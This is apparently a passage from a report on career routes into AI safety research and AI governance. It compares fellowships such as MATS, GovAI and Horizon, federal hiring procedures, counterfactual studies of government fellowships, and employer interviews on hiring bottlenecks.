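Alumni of GovAI's 2025 fellowship rounds have already joined the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several think tanks. GovAI doesn't say how many joined each, so it is unclear how many entered government.

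Some people stay at GovAI for longer as Research Scholars, who hold one-year visiting posts. GovAI had 15 scholars in 2025 and planned to support 18 to 20 in 2026. A few scholars and other staff went on secondment to the UK's technology department or the OECD, an international organisation that advises governments. Secondment gives think-tank researchers some experience of government without a civil service application. GovAI offered three former scholars more permanent roles as Research Fellows, so "fellow" can mean either a three-month trainee or a member of staff.

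GovAI also has a track for people who don't want to do research. In its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners, which in summer 2026 included the AI Security Institute. The work can give a government team some evidence of a fellow's abilities, but the fellow would still need to apply for a job there.

### IAPS and Talos

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, runs a full-time fellowship from June to August. Opportunities for Youth (2026) describes it as fully funded and open to people from undergraduates to senior experts. Fellows can work in Washington or remotely, which makes it one of the few ways to train in US AI policy without moving.

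IAPS reports its fellows' job outcomes through individual profiles. After the 2024 round, it reported that one fellow had become a senior manager in responsible AI at Microsoft and that another, a former software engineer, had accepted a job at GovAI. The engineer's move shows that a technical person can get into governance through a three-month programme. The Microsoft job was probably not the fellow's first, since its title includes "senior".

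Some fellows come from another fellowship. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists someone who had worked at the Foreign Office and had just finished a winter fellowship at GovAI. That person took two fellowships in a row despite having government experience, perhaps to change subject or country. A newcomer who does the same can spend half a year in fellowships, plus the time between them.

Talos Network prepares people for AI policy work in Europe. In the sample of LinkedIn profiles that Clay collected, 32.3% of Talos fellows had also done another fellowship, compared with 21.5% across all nine programmes. This suggests that Talos is often one of several steps, but the figure doesn't show how many fellows went on to jobs. Some may have done the other programme first and gone straight from Talos into a job.

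### Junior jobs at think tanks

Think tanks also hire people directly. The Open Markets Institute, which works on competition policy, advertised a fellow position in media, technology and AI policy that required a bachelor's degree in law, policy, journalism or a similar field. It asked for a résumé, a one-page letter and a writing sample, and reviewed applications as they arrived. A good candidate could get such a job sooner than someone waiting for a fellowship's annual deadline, but the institute gave no date for a decision.

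Some of the larger think tanks take people from fellowships. GovAI names RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as places where its alumni have worked. RAND has also recruited Horizon fellows. These connections are useful to a newcomer, but they don't show how many junior jobs either organisation offers or how long it takes to fill them.

ERA lists employers for 27 alumni, at least ten of whom work at policy think tanks, including four at GovAI and two at RAND. ERA runs both technical and governance projects, so these alumni may not have switched fields.

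The list is slightly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but according to ERA's profile of her, she works on AI governance at Microsoft. She had a master's degree in public affairs before she joined ERA in 2023. Afterwards she pursued opportunities with the UN and the US government, was a GovAI Research Scholar, and then moved to Microsoft. Her career shows that a person can work in governance almost continuously for several years while moving between employers and temporary posts.

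### Months to a first policy salary

The research timeline started at the deadline for a successful application. The same starting point works for Horizon and for GovAI's Washington fellowship, which closed to applicants on 12 July 2026. The table below includes an assumed three-month job search after funding ends for fellows who need a new job.

| Months since the deadline | MATS, no extension | GovAI, Washington | Horizon junior fellow | Horizon fellow |
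|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First stipend or salary | 4½ (stipend) | 6 (stipend) | 9–12 (salary) | 9–12 (salary) |
| End of first term | 7 | 9 | 15–18 | 21–24 |
| New job with no gap | 7 | 9 | 15–18 | 21–24 |
| New job after a three-month search | 10 | 12 | 18–21 | 24–27 |

Horizon and GovAI fellows both start earning a policy salary after 9 to 12 months, Horizon fellows when their placement starts and GovAI fellows when they start their next job. A MATS fellow who skips the extension can start a salaried research job two months sooner than a GovAI fellow, assuming both find work equally fast. However, most MATS fellows take the extension, and those with a job waiting start it after 13 to 20 months. Policy fellowships are therefore about as fast as research fellowships, and often faster for people who want a salary.

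The dates of permanent jobs are harder to compare. A Horizon fellow may not get one until the third year after applying, especially after a renewal, but by then has done a year or two of policy work. A research fellow who gets a job in month 7 has had about three months of supervised training. Counting the whole Horizon term as waiting time would equate a year of work in a congressional office with a year of unsuccessful job applications.

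The slow start may also cost Horizon fellows less than it appears, because they can keep earning in their current jobs during training and matching. GovAI and MATS fellows normally have to stop other full-time work months before they know whether a job will follow.

Horizon takes applications once a year, so someone rejected from the 2026 cohort and accepted at the next attempt would start 21 to 24 months after first applying. GovAI hosted three cohorts in 2025, two of them in London, which gives people who can work in both the US and the UK more chances.

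An ordinary federal job is quicker than any of these routes once a suitable vacancy exists, since the average hire takes a little over three months. Fellowships mainly save preparation time. A software engineer with three years of relevant work can join Horizon without first studying policy or working up from a junior government post, but Horizon looks for people who know their subject well, whether from work, courses, research or serious independent study.

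Horizon has a faster programme for people who need less preparation. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) describes a fellowship that places people in executive branch offices as soon as possible after a July deadline. The programme is not for beginners, as fellows typically have two to six or more years of relevant experience. They earn at least $170,000 and must be US citizens. Horizon prefers people who have held a security clearance because they can start sooner, though some placements don't require one.

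Horizon's Career Accelerator is a part-time, remote programme that helps participants find policy jobs. Horizon (2026) recommends it to mid-career professionals who need money and contacts for a transition of 3 to 12 months. Its first two cohorts had more than 60 participants and received about $400,000 in career grants, an average of less than $7,000 per participant. That average wouldn't support many people for a year, although individual grants can reach $100,000 and some participants may need no money.

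### From a fixed term to a permanent job

Even a fellow who does well needs an office with a post to fill. To keep a fellow whom Horizon has been paying, a federal agency presumably has to find the money and use one of its own hiring procedures. Hiring usually takes three months, but the agency can start before the fellowship ends, so the fellow needn't have a gap in work. A hiring freeze or a rejected vacancy request could still leave the fellow without a job, even if their manager wants them to stay.

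Congressional offices have fewer procedural obstacles but very few jobs that deal only with AI. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no House member appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Nate Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to become the first to do so by recruiting an AI fellow for the Congress that begins in January 2027. He wanted someone with expertise in AI, policy research or national security.

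Most congressional staffers who handle AI also handle several other subjects, so an AI specialist who finishes a fellowship in Congress may have to become more of a generalist to stay. Committees probably suit specialists best, since committee staff usually supply the technical knowledge. But the party in power hires most of these staff, so a fellow with good contacts in one party can lose a likely job at the next election.

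Fellows may find it easier to stay on at think tanks. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30, and planned to enlarge its research team of 17 by 25% to 50% in 2026. That would add at most eight or nine researchers, but GovAI's own fellowships train around 100 people a year, so most fellows will have to find work elsewhere.

### Few places and shared funders

Policy fellowships take far fewer people than research fellowships. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies roughly 15 to 20 that prepare people for AI governance and gives a guess of mid-hundreds of graduates each year. It estimates 2,000 to 2,500 for research fellowships, so governance would have about one training place for every four or five in research, and fewer if the Horizon fellows who work on biotechnology are excluded. At least a few governance programmes also left places empty, perhaps because they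 couldn't find enough people who met their requirements.

Location and immigration requirements exclude some otherwise qualified applicants. Horizon fellows must have the right to work in the United States and live in the Washington area during their placement. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington programme. It sponsors them for its London programme, but they last three months, so a foreign fellow who then finds a British job would need another visa. Lacking US citizenship can still be an obstacle to a permanent federal job after a fellowship.

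The programmes also depend on some of the same donors. Horizon started with $2.9 million from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and received $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, which belongs to Coefficient's funders, Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Coefficient had previously supported a similar fellowship of its own, with 15 people in its first class. It also funds GovAI, whose spending almost doubled to $11.9 million in 2025. If Coefficient changed its priorities, both routes could shrink at once. However, Horizon has other donors, and in January it named staff capacity as the main limit on its growth.

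Private funding has attracted criticism too. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funders. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that its donors and fellows hold a range of political views, and that the hosts direct all of the fellows' work. Congress or an agency could still restrict such arrangements, which would hurt people who planned to enter government this way.

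Fellows usually have only informal power, even inside government. A fellow in a congressional office can draft and advise, but the elected member decides. Fellows can still work close to important decisions. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill giving American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips, which legislators then added to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. His office didn't respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the chip bill.

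## Studies comparing fellows with unsuccessful applicants

Among MATS alumni, 75% work in AI safety or security, and more than 90% of Horizon alumni work in policy and government. Both groups probably include people who would have found similar work without a fellowship, so neither figure measures how much difference the programme made.

The counterfactual effect of a fellowship is the difference between what happened to the fellows and what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers estimate it from similar applicants who were rejected. Suppose 80% of a programme's fellows find jobs in the field, and so do 60% of the finalists it rejected. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the programme raised its fellows' chances by 20 percentage points. A programme that placed 50% of its fellows would have twice that effect if 10% of similar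 rejected finalists found jobs.

A fellowship can also help people enter the field sooner without changing the share who eventually work in it. If 80% of both fellows and finalists work in the field after three years, but fellows typically started in month 10 and finalists in month 22, the fellowship sped up entry by a year and had no effect on placement.

### Government fellowships in the United States

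*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025), from the People Lab at Harvard Kennedy School, is the largest study of this kind. It compares fellows with finalists from the Presidential Management Fellows Program (PMF), Foster America, Govern For America and the Public Rights Project. Fellows work in government alongside career staff for one or two years. The finalists reached the last stage of selection but did not receive an offer or, in some programmes, a placement.

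The researchers tracked the careers of 2,141 people from 17 cohorts for up to ten years before they applied and up to nine years afterwards. The data came from Revelio Labs, which compiles public professional profiles, so the results don't depend on who answers a survey. Any federal, state or local job counted as government employment.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. In an invented example, 10% of future fellows and 5% of future finalists had government jobs before applying, and 70% and 35% had them afterwards. The changes are 60 and 30 percentage points, so the estimated effect is 30 points. Comparing only the later rates would give 35 points, because it would attribute to the programme the 5-point difference that already existed.

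Linos and colleagues estimated that fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in government in the first year after the fellowship. The gap then narrowed but remained statistically significant for at least eight years after the fellowship began, or six or seven years after it ended. Fellows were about as likely as finalists to have a job or to be in graduate school. Finalists more often went into education or academia (by 12 points), professional services (7) and other private-sector work (6).

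However, 57% of the finalists also worked in government at some point after the fellowship period, so most of them got in without it. The narrowing gap alone doesn't show whether finalists were arriving late, which would mean the fellowship mainly made entry faster, or fellows were leaving, which would mean its effect wore off.

In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos argued that the main obstacle to government work is access rather than motivation. Fellows apply once for many possible posts, join as a group and gain some prestige. These are plausible reasons for the effect, but the study didn't test them.

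### Finalists whom no agency hired

The study's main weakness is that fellowships weren't assigned at random. PMF finalists still had to find a federal agency willing to hire them, and the Federation of American Scientists describes years in which only about half did. In early 2014, more than 400 finalists from the class of 2013 were close to the deadline without a job, according to Roll Call's *Staffers Left Behind* (2014). Many had already given up and taken other work.

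For PMF, then, the study partly compares people whom agencies hired with people they did not. Agencies presumably chose the stronger candidates, and the finalists least set on working in government may have been the first to accept other jobs. Both effects would make the fellowship look more effective than it was.

Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between the groups, but it can't remove the effect of a good private-sector offer that arrives during the job search. The fellowships are also meant for people with little public-sector experience, so applicants' earlier jobs are weak evidence of who was heading for government. Linos and colleagues describe their estimates as adjusted, but their brief doesn't list the characteristics they adjusted for.

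The 30 points also include fellows who stayed in the agency where they had been working. This chance to stay is a benefit of the programme, but most alignment fellowships can't offer it because they don't place fellows in jobs that could become permanent. The Trump administration has ended PMF, so new applicants can't use it to enter government.

### A summer fellowship in Boston

A smaller study avoids the problem of agencies choosing the fellows. The Rappaport Public Policy Fellowship paid graduate students $7,000 to work for a summer in state or local government around Boston. About 100 people applied each year, staff chose roughly 25 finalists, and a committee of outsiders helped pick the fellows. *The Impact of the Rappaport Public Policy Fellows Program on Career Trajectories* (Glaeser, Luberoff and colleagues, 2011) compared 102 former fellows with 91 unsuccessful finalists, excluding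 people who were still students.

Of the fellows, 40.2% worked in government, compared with 26.4% of the finalists. Because the groups were small, the 13.8-point difference is compatible with a true effect of anywhere from about 1 to 27 points. The difference barely changed when the researchers controlled for gender, fellowship year and whether the person had studied at Harvard. Harvard attendance needed checking because 69% of the finalists had studied there, compared with only half of the fellows.

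Glaeser and colleagues couldn't find 29 of the 148 unsuccessful finalists online. If all 29 had jobs, about 24 would need to be in government to eliminate the difference, which seems unlikely. Glaeser and colleagues suspected that public employees were easier to find than private ones, in which case the missing data made the effect look smaller than it was. They couldn't rule out that the committee had picked people who were already more likely to enter government, although they recalled that its decisions often depended on signs of energy or ability. The evaluation also wasn't independent, because they worked for the institute that ran the fellowship or its sister centre.

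Liebman, Poftak and colleagues (2015) updated the comparison with 141 fellows and 131 runners-up. The gap in current public-sector work was about 12 percentage points, but the gap in ever having worked in the public sector was wider, at 54.5% of fellows and about 36% of runners-up. A short fellowship can therefore be associated with lasting differences in people's careers, and around 100 alumni can be enough for a useful comparison.

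### Applicants near a cut-off score

Teach For America (TFA), which recruits graduates to teach for two years in low-income communities, allows a stricter test. From 2007 it gave each interviewed applicant a single score and admitted people above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 70, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably very similar, but only one gets in. A sharp difference in later careers between applicants just above and just below the cut-off is good evidence that the programme caused it. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

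Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, estimated that serving in Teach For America (TFA) made people 43.3 percentage points more likely to work in education a year after their service ended. Interviewers would have struggled to score favoured applicants just above the admission cutoff, because they gave scores months before TFA knew how many places it had.

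But only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants answered the survey. Dobbie and Fryer found no sign that response rates jumped at the cut-off, though people who replied could still differ in ways the data don't capture. In an earlier version, *The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2011), Dobbie and Fryer acknowledged that the effect could be negative under extreme assumptions about the people who didn't reply.

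The effect of an alignment fellowship is probably smaller than 43 points. Dobbie and Fryer believe that the vast majority of TFA applicants would not have taught without the programme, and TFA gives those it accepts a full teaching job for two years. MATS applicants are often already trying to enter the field, and those it rejects can apply to Astra or Anthropic's programme.

Jung, Robinson and Loeb (2025), in *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline*, studied a lighter commitment, TFA's Ignite tutoring fellowship for college students. Using the admissions cut-off and data on about 6,000 applicants, they found that tutoring raised the share who later applied to TFA's teaching programme from 6.7% to nearly 19%. The study measured applications rather than jobs, and some rejected applicants may have become teachers by another route.

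Jung and colleagues found a 14-point increase among students outside education and little effect on education majors, who had already committed to teaching. The 14-point estimate is statistically weak, but the pattern makes sense. An alignment fellowship might also have little effect on people already set on research and a much larger effect on people who are undecided, including those considering policy.

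### No published comparison for alignment programmes

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, Astra, Anthropic's fellowship and Horizon. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual effect relied on participants' own opinions.

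In reply, MATS's Ryan Kidd cited the 2024 alumni survey, in which 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and 24% said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month. These answers are about publications rather than jobs, and people are poor judges of what they would have done without the program. MATS itself describes alumni's views of its influence as subjective and not a controlled estimate.

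Kidd also said that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving had done detailed evaluations of MATS but had not released them. The evaluations may contain better evidence.

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp commissioned from Arb Research, estimates that 5–10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. As Thomas-Walters points out, the assessment also acknowledges that some of them may not have needed the camp, because it attracts people who are already interested.

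Thomas-Walters makes a similar argument about MATS, where 30% of surveyed alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway. Kidd replied that the strongest applicants would presumably take a full-time job instead if they could get one. Neither point is conclusive, because employers might not have hired someone who was willing to work unpaid, and an applicant with no better offer at the start of the year could still have received one later in the year.

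### A test with MATS and Horizon finalists

Both programmes could compare their fellows with unsuccessful finalists without changing how they admit anyone. The cut-off design that Thomas-Walters recommends, like the one used in the TFA studies, would not work well for MATS's summer 2026 round. MATS used its score only to choose who reached the last stage, and mentors almost never ranked the people with the lowest scores in that stage, so hardly anyone just above the cut-off became a fellow.

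The waiting list is a better source because it seems to consist of applicants whom mentors ranked but who didn't get an offer.

| | MATS, summer 2026 | Horizon, cohorts since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted group | 126 people with offers | about 115 fellows, including 35 from 2026 |
| Comparison group | about 63 people on the waiting list | finalists who got no offer |
| Main outcome | first salaried job in technical alignment research | first policy job that Horizon doesn't fund, with government counted separately |
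| Starting date | application deadline, 18 January 2026 | each cohort's application deadline |
| When to count | after 12, 24 and 36 months | after 24, 36 and 48 months |

Grants, funded extensions and further fellowships would not count as jobs. Applicants for MATS's policy projects would need to be counted separately. Thomas-Walters suggests checking outcomes 18 months after the admission decision, but that is too early for many MATS fellows, since an extension can last a year. Horizon's funding can last two years, so a study of its fellows would need to wait even longer. Recording the first day of each job would also help show how well MATS meets what Kidd calls its main goal, getting people into AI safety careers as fast as possible.

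If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list found jobs, a study of one MATS round would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 80% and 70%, the chance would be about 30%, and pooling five rounds of the same size would raise it to about 90%. A single Horizon cohort would be too small, because with 35 fellows and 35 finalists, even a 20-point gap would be compatible with no effect.

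The most likely bias favours the programmes, because mentors offered places to the people they preferred. MATS could reduce this bias by comparing the last person each mentor accepted with the first one left on the waiting list, though this would shrink the sample. The result would apply to borderline candidates and might not hold for the strongest ones. Selection seems noisy at this level, since application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts.

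Some people on the waiting list will join another fellowship or get into MATS later. The comparison would then measure the effect of an offer from MATS in that round, which is probably smaller than the effect of doing a fellowship rather than none. Researchers should keep people who declined their offers in the admitted group. Some may have declined because they had found a job, and leaving them out would make MATS look less effective.

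MATS and Horizon know their alumni better than the applicants they rejected, so they could trace the alumni's jobs more easily. An outside researcher could search public profiles for both groups without knowing who had been a fellow. Thomas-Walters adds that applicants supplied their data for admissions, so a programme would need new consent or a documented legal basis to use it for research.

Even a well-run comparison could overstate how much a fellowship adds to the field. Suppose two equally good candidates want the only available job, and the one who did a fellowship gets it. The fellowship appears to raise the chance of being hired by 100 percentage points, but the field would have gained one researcher either way. To find out whether fellowships add researchers or only change who gets hired, evaluators would have to ask employers whom they would have hired otherwise.

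## What employers say about why the two routes differ

In late 2025, MATS held 23 interviews about the people organisations need and what stops them from hiring more. It didn't ask interviewees to compare research with government, but their answers help test five common explanations for why people enter the two fields at different speeds, especially when combined with the official hiring rules.

Federal hiring takes less time on average than a successful MATS applicant waits for a first stipend, so research isn't faster at every stage. Explaining the difference well therefore requires identifying which part of the process each cause slows down.

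### Too few supervisors

John Teichman of MATS conducted all the interviews. Most interviewees had founded an organisation, led a team or programme, or managed hiring. They came from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and public bodies, but few of the interviews were about governance. MATS describes the results as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't report how many employers made each point. MATS also has a stake in its conclusion that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, because it runs one and asks for donations at the end of the article.

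The main finding was a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation with money to hire may still be unable to take on a beginner. It looks instead for people who can set their own direction and contribute straight away.

Suppose a team has five senior researchers who can each supervise two juniors, and all ten junior places are filled. If two of the juniors learn to supervise within a year, the team will have seven seniors, room for 14 juniors and eight juniors remaining, so it can hire six more. Doubling the team's budget at the start of the year would not have created those openings sooner, unless the team could find experienced supervisors elsewhere.

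BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives a similar account. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, found that hiring managers in research, policy and communications wanted people who could lead work independently. Candidates didn't need years of experience in AI safety, and a few impressive projects could be enough track record. But most of BlueDot's example profiles are for team leads, so they are less informative about junior jobs. BlueDot also recommends its own course as the way to get started.

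The shortage helps explain why employers care so much about having worked with a candidate. They told MATS that they can't risk hiring mistakes when supervision is so scarce, and that direct experience of someone's work is much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

### Showing skill in a short project

Newcomers may find it easier to demonstrate research skill in a few months than political judgement. MATS's governance interviews support the point about political judgement. Employers said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. They thought people learn much of this only through mentorships and internships in government, and they considered a placement in a real policy process far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation.

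The evidence for the first part is mixed. Employers also told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. MATS thinks the most important skill may be research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and plan projects of a sensible size, and says it is hard to develop.

Some employers suggested four-week work trials instead, which they thought would let them assess four to five times as many candidates. Only three trials fit into a 12-week fellowship, so mentors would also have to take on more people at once. The trials would produce less research and probably teach candidates less, but they could help well-prepared people get jobs sooner.

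Employers can also test some policy skills quickly. Governance work consists largely of explaining technical issues to non-experts, and a writing sample or short work test can show whether someone does this well, though not whether they would keep a legislator's trust through a difficult negotiation.

Mistakes may also do more harm in policy. A reader commenting on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* suggested that weak research usually does little harm beyond wasting a mentor's time, whereas poor operations work can damage an organisation. The comment wasn't about policy, but a think tank could similarly lose access to an office after a badly judged briefing. That would give policy employers a good reason to prefer experienced people.

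The difficulty of showing judgement mostly lengthens the time people spend preparing for governance jobs. In research, the delay may come after the first job, because a fellow can be hired for running experiments well and then need several years to develop the research taste that leads to an influential post.

### Hiring someone after mentoring them

A non-profit can offer a fellow a job on the last day of the fellowship. A federal manager usually has less freedom to hire someone they have mentored for a summer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law requires a public listing of competitive-service vacancies that last more than a year and are open to people outside the agency's workforce.

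The manager also can't design the competition to favour one candidate. The Office of Special Counsel's *Granting an Unauthorized Preference* lists several ways managers break this rule, including tailoring the job description to one person, delaying recruitment until that person can apply, and advertising again because the person missed the first notice. A manager who does any of this to help a particular candidate breaks the law even if the candidate gains no advantage.

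FEDweek's *MSPB: Case Offers Cautionary Tale* describes a case in which a manager's preferred candidate wasn't referred for a vacancy. Two personnel specialists faced charges of helping the manager by cancelling the vacancy and issuing a new notice tailored to that candidate. An administrative law judge found that one of them had committed a prohibited practice because he knew the manager's motive.

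These rules still let managers hire people they know. A former intern can win a fair competition or convert to a permanent post, and managers can fill some posts by direct hire. According to OPM's *Merit Hiring Plan FAQs* (2025), a direct-hire authority for posts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), acquisitions and cyber security runs until the end of 2028. OPM's examples of STEM jobs include computer scientists, statisticians and economists. Some policy analysts might qualify as economists, but the authority is more useful to people with technical training than to policy generalists.

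Private employers also face hiring constraints. MATS found that internal headcount limits kept some larger organisations from growing even though they clearly had the capacity. AI companies also fill many of the jobs building safety methods into products with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, so a research fellow may never get a chance to apply.

Open competition slows entry mainly by making the outcome uncertain. Skipping it would save only weeks, but an intern who can't convert the internship directly into a job, and who then loses the competition to an outside candidate, has to start again somewhere else.

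A newer requirement could add to the wait. Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan*, an agency's hiring committee reviews the chosen candidate's file and must approve the selection before the agency makes a tentative offer. However, OPM now describes the four essay questions in federal applications as optional.

None of this explains delays at think tanks, which can hire the people they mentor just as research non-profits can.

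### Who pays for training

Donors and AI companies pay for many of the training posts in alignment research. MATS says it could not run its upcoming programmes without funding from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. According to its job advertisement *Program Talent Manager*, MATS plans to run at least three cohorts a year, each with more than 100 fellows and 50 mentors, which would total over 300 fellows a year.

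Earlier US government schemes for technologists were smaller. According to LawAI's *US Tech Force*, the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort, and the government hired around 250 people in about a year through the AI Talent Surge, which began in October 2023.

Private money also pays for governance training, so it can't fully explain the difference. Governance still has far fewer fellowship places than research. This could be because donors prefer research or because governance programmes struggle to find suitable applicants, and the MATS interviews don't show which.

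Funding mainly helps people get a first stipend sooner, which lets them prepare full-time without living on savings. It does much less to help them get a first entry role sooner. A donor can pay for another 100 fellows within a year, but can't produce the senior researchers needed to supervise them in permanent jobs. Each MATS cohort also needs more than 50 mentors, whose time is already scarce. More training posts could even lengthen job searches, because more people would finish training at the same time and compete for the same openings.

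### Citizenship, vetting and credentials

The citizenship rule doesn't delay US citizens, but it excludes other applicants until they become citizens. A permanent resident usually has to wait five years before applying for citizenship. Research may therefore be much faster to enter for someone from abroad, even though an American with the same skills could enter government in a few months.

Vetting lengthens administrative processing, but mainly for national security jobs that people can't begin on a preliminary determination.

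Formal credentials explain less of the difference between the two routes than they seem to. Federal degree rules can be stricter for technical officials than for policy staff. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a Department of Defense engineering job that requires an engineering degree. For most policy jobs, gaining enough relevant experience probably takes longer than meeting any degree requirement.

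The US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for two-year federal jobs, is a partial test of these explanations. If policy credentials were the main cause of delay, agencies should have been able to hire these technologists quickly.

OPM missed its target of 1,000 Tech Force hires by the end of March 2026. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) reported that month that agencies had only just received the first two lists of eligible candidates, for jobs in software and data engineering. In November, FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) put the programme at roughly half its initial goal, and Robles (2026) gave a similar total in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*. Both totals were much higher than the figure FedScoop had reported around the end of May.

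| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | applications open |
| March 2026 | agencies receive the first lists of candidates |
| Mid-April | agencies have more than 700 names to consider |
| Late May | about 10 people have started work |
| Mid-November | about 500 people have started work |

Someone who applied to Tech Force at its launch and was among the first ten to start would have waited about five months. That is slightly longer than the four and a half months between MATS's application deadline and its first stipend, although the Tech Force job pays a salary and lasts two years. Most successful Tech Force applicants waited longer, unless they applied later.

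Government hiring can therefore be slow for technical staff too, even when OPM has already assessed the candidates. Some of the early delay probably came from setting up a new programme, because agencies brought in an average of more than 80 people a month between late May and mid-November. Tech Force doesn't show how long policy staff would have waited under the same arrangements, so policy hiring could still be slower.

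### Fewer openings

Entry into governance may also be slower because there are fewer jobs, especially for beginners. MeriTalk cites a Pew Research Center finding that fewer than 9% of federal employees are under 30. This may be because agencies offer few entry-level jobs, or because young people prefer to work elsewhere, as Newhouse's report of their declining interest suggests. The government is short of applicants for some jobs, but probably not for the few that deal mainly with AI policy.

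Junior research jobs also seem scarce. Among the few openings in AIS Hiring Snapshot that specified minimum experience, the median requirement was four years, which a fellow with one year of research experience wouldn't meet.

The number of jobs matters less than the number of credible applicants for each one. Ten policy jobs with 50 credible applicants would be easier to get than 40 research jobs with 400, because one in five applicants would succeed instead of one in ten. Neither MATS nor BlueDot gives counts of credible applicants. Fellowships' published application figures don't help much, because they include many people with little chance of getting in.

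A shortage of openings makes it take longer to win a post, and it could delay entry to government jobs much more than vetting does. For a qualified US citizen, it is probably a bigger obstacle than the hiring procedure. Dana, the hypothetical statistics graduate, could expect to spend most of her time looking for a vacancy she could win, so a faster background check would barely shorten the wait. Someone without relevant experience needs time to get it first.

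### Why governments keep these safeguards

Some of the rules that slow government hiring exist for good reasons. Before the Pendleton Act of 1883, people largely got federal jobs through political affiliation or personal connections, according to the Congressional Research Service. The act created a civil service that hires people on their relative qualifications after open competition. The Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal agency, still treats personal favouritism as a threat to that system. Its *Preserving the Integrity of the Federal Merit Systems* sets out the principles that agencies should select people on relative ability and protect employees from arbitrary action.

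Open competition is fairest to people without connections, but research employers give much more weight to an assessment from an AI safety researcher they know than to an ordinary academic reference. They told MATS that academic references are of little use because every professor calls their students brilliant. This makes sense for a small team, where one bad hire can do a lot of damage, but it puts a capable person with an unknown supervisor at a disadvantage.

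Hiring mostly from one's own circle would do more damage in government than at a non-profit. The non-profit may miss good people and end up with staff who think alike, but a government agency would give a small network power over companies and the public, who can't choose another regulator. This concern is especially relevant to AI policy, where the same donors support many of the training programmes.

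Security checks cover matters such as debts and foreign contacts. A research mentor can judge whether someone designs good experiments, but usually knows little about these. Officials who test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons may need to see information that would be dangerous if it leaked, so a wait of several months seems reasonable for them.

MSPB's *The Impact of Recruitment Strategy on Fair and Open Competition* warns that special hiring authorities, which speed up hiring, can restrict who gets to apply, and that managers may misuse them to select favourites. Governments can save time more safely through measures such as shared candidate lists, which still require a competition, and preliminary determinations, which still require a full investigation. Neither measure helps someone who lacks the experience to qualify for a list.

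These safeguards don't fully protect officials from political pressure. Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* reported in June 2026 on the transfer of federal staff to Schedule Policy/Career, which makes officials in policy-influencing posts easier to dismiss. Supporters argue this makes officials more accountable to an elected president, while critics fear it will reward loyalty over competence. The change makes a government policy career less secure for people who spend years preparing for one, though it doesn't directly affect how long hiring takes.

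### AI and junior research jobs

Getting into research could take longer as AI takes over work that junior researchers now do. The employers MATS interviewed expected demand to fall for junior technical execution roles, in which people mainly carry out others' plans. They expected this to happen within two to five years of the interviews, or between late 2027 and late 2030.

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had completely changed in three years. They increasingly use AI agents, which can build entire software features without step-by-step instructions. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and others later had to rewrite it. MATS concludes that automation may raise the standard people have to meet instead of making it easier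 for beginners to contribute.

AI agents could make the supervision shortage worse. Suppose a senior researcher has ten hours a week to supervise either two juniors or several AI agents. If the agents complete more experiments in that time, the researcher has less reason to take on a junior, even one who costs the team nothing. But a field that stops hiring juniors would eventually have even fewer senior researchers to supervise anyone. AI tools could also ease the shortage by helping good juniors run projects with less supervision.

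At the end of 2025, employers still strongly preferred what MATS calls Iterators, people who quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new research directions, to become more valuable within two years. Many newcomers find it easier to become an Iterator, so this change could add years of preparation for those who can't yet develop their own agenda.

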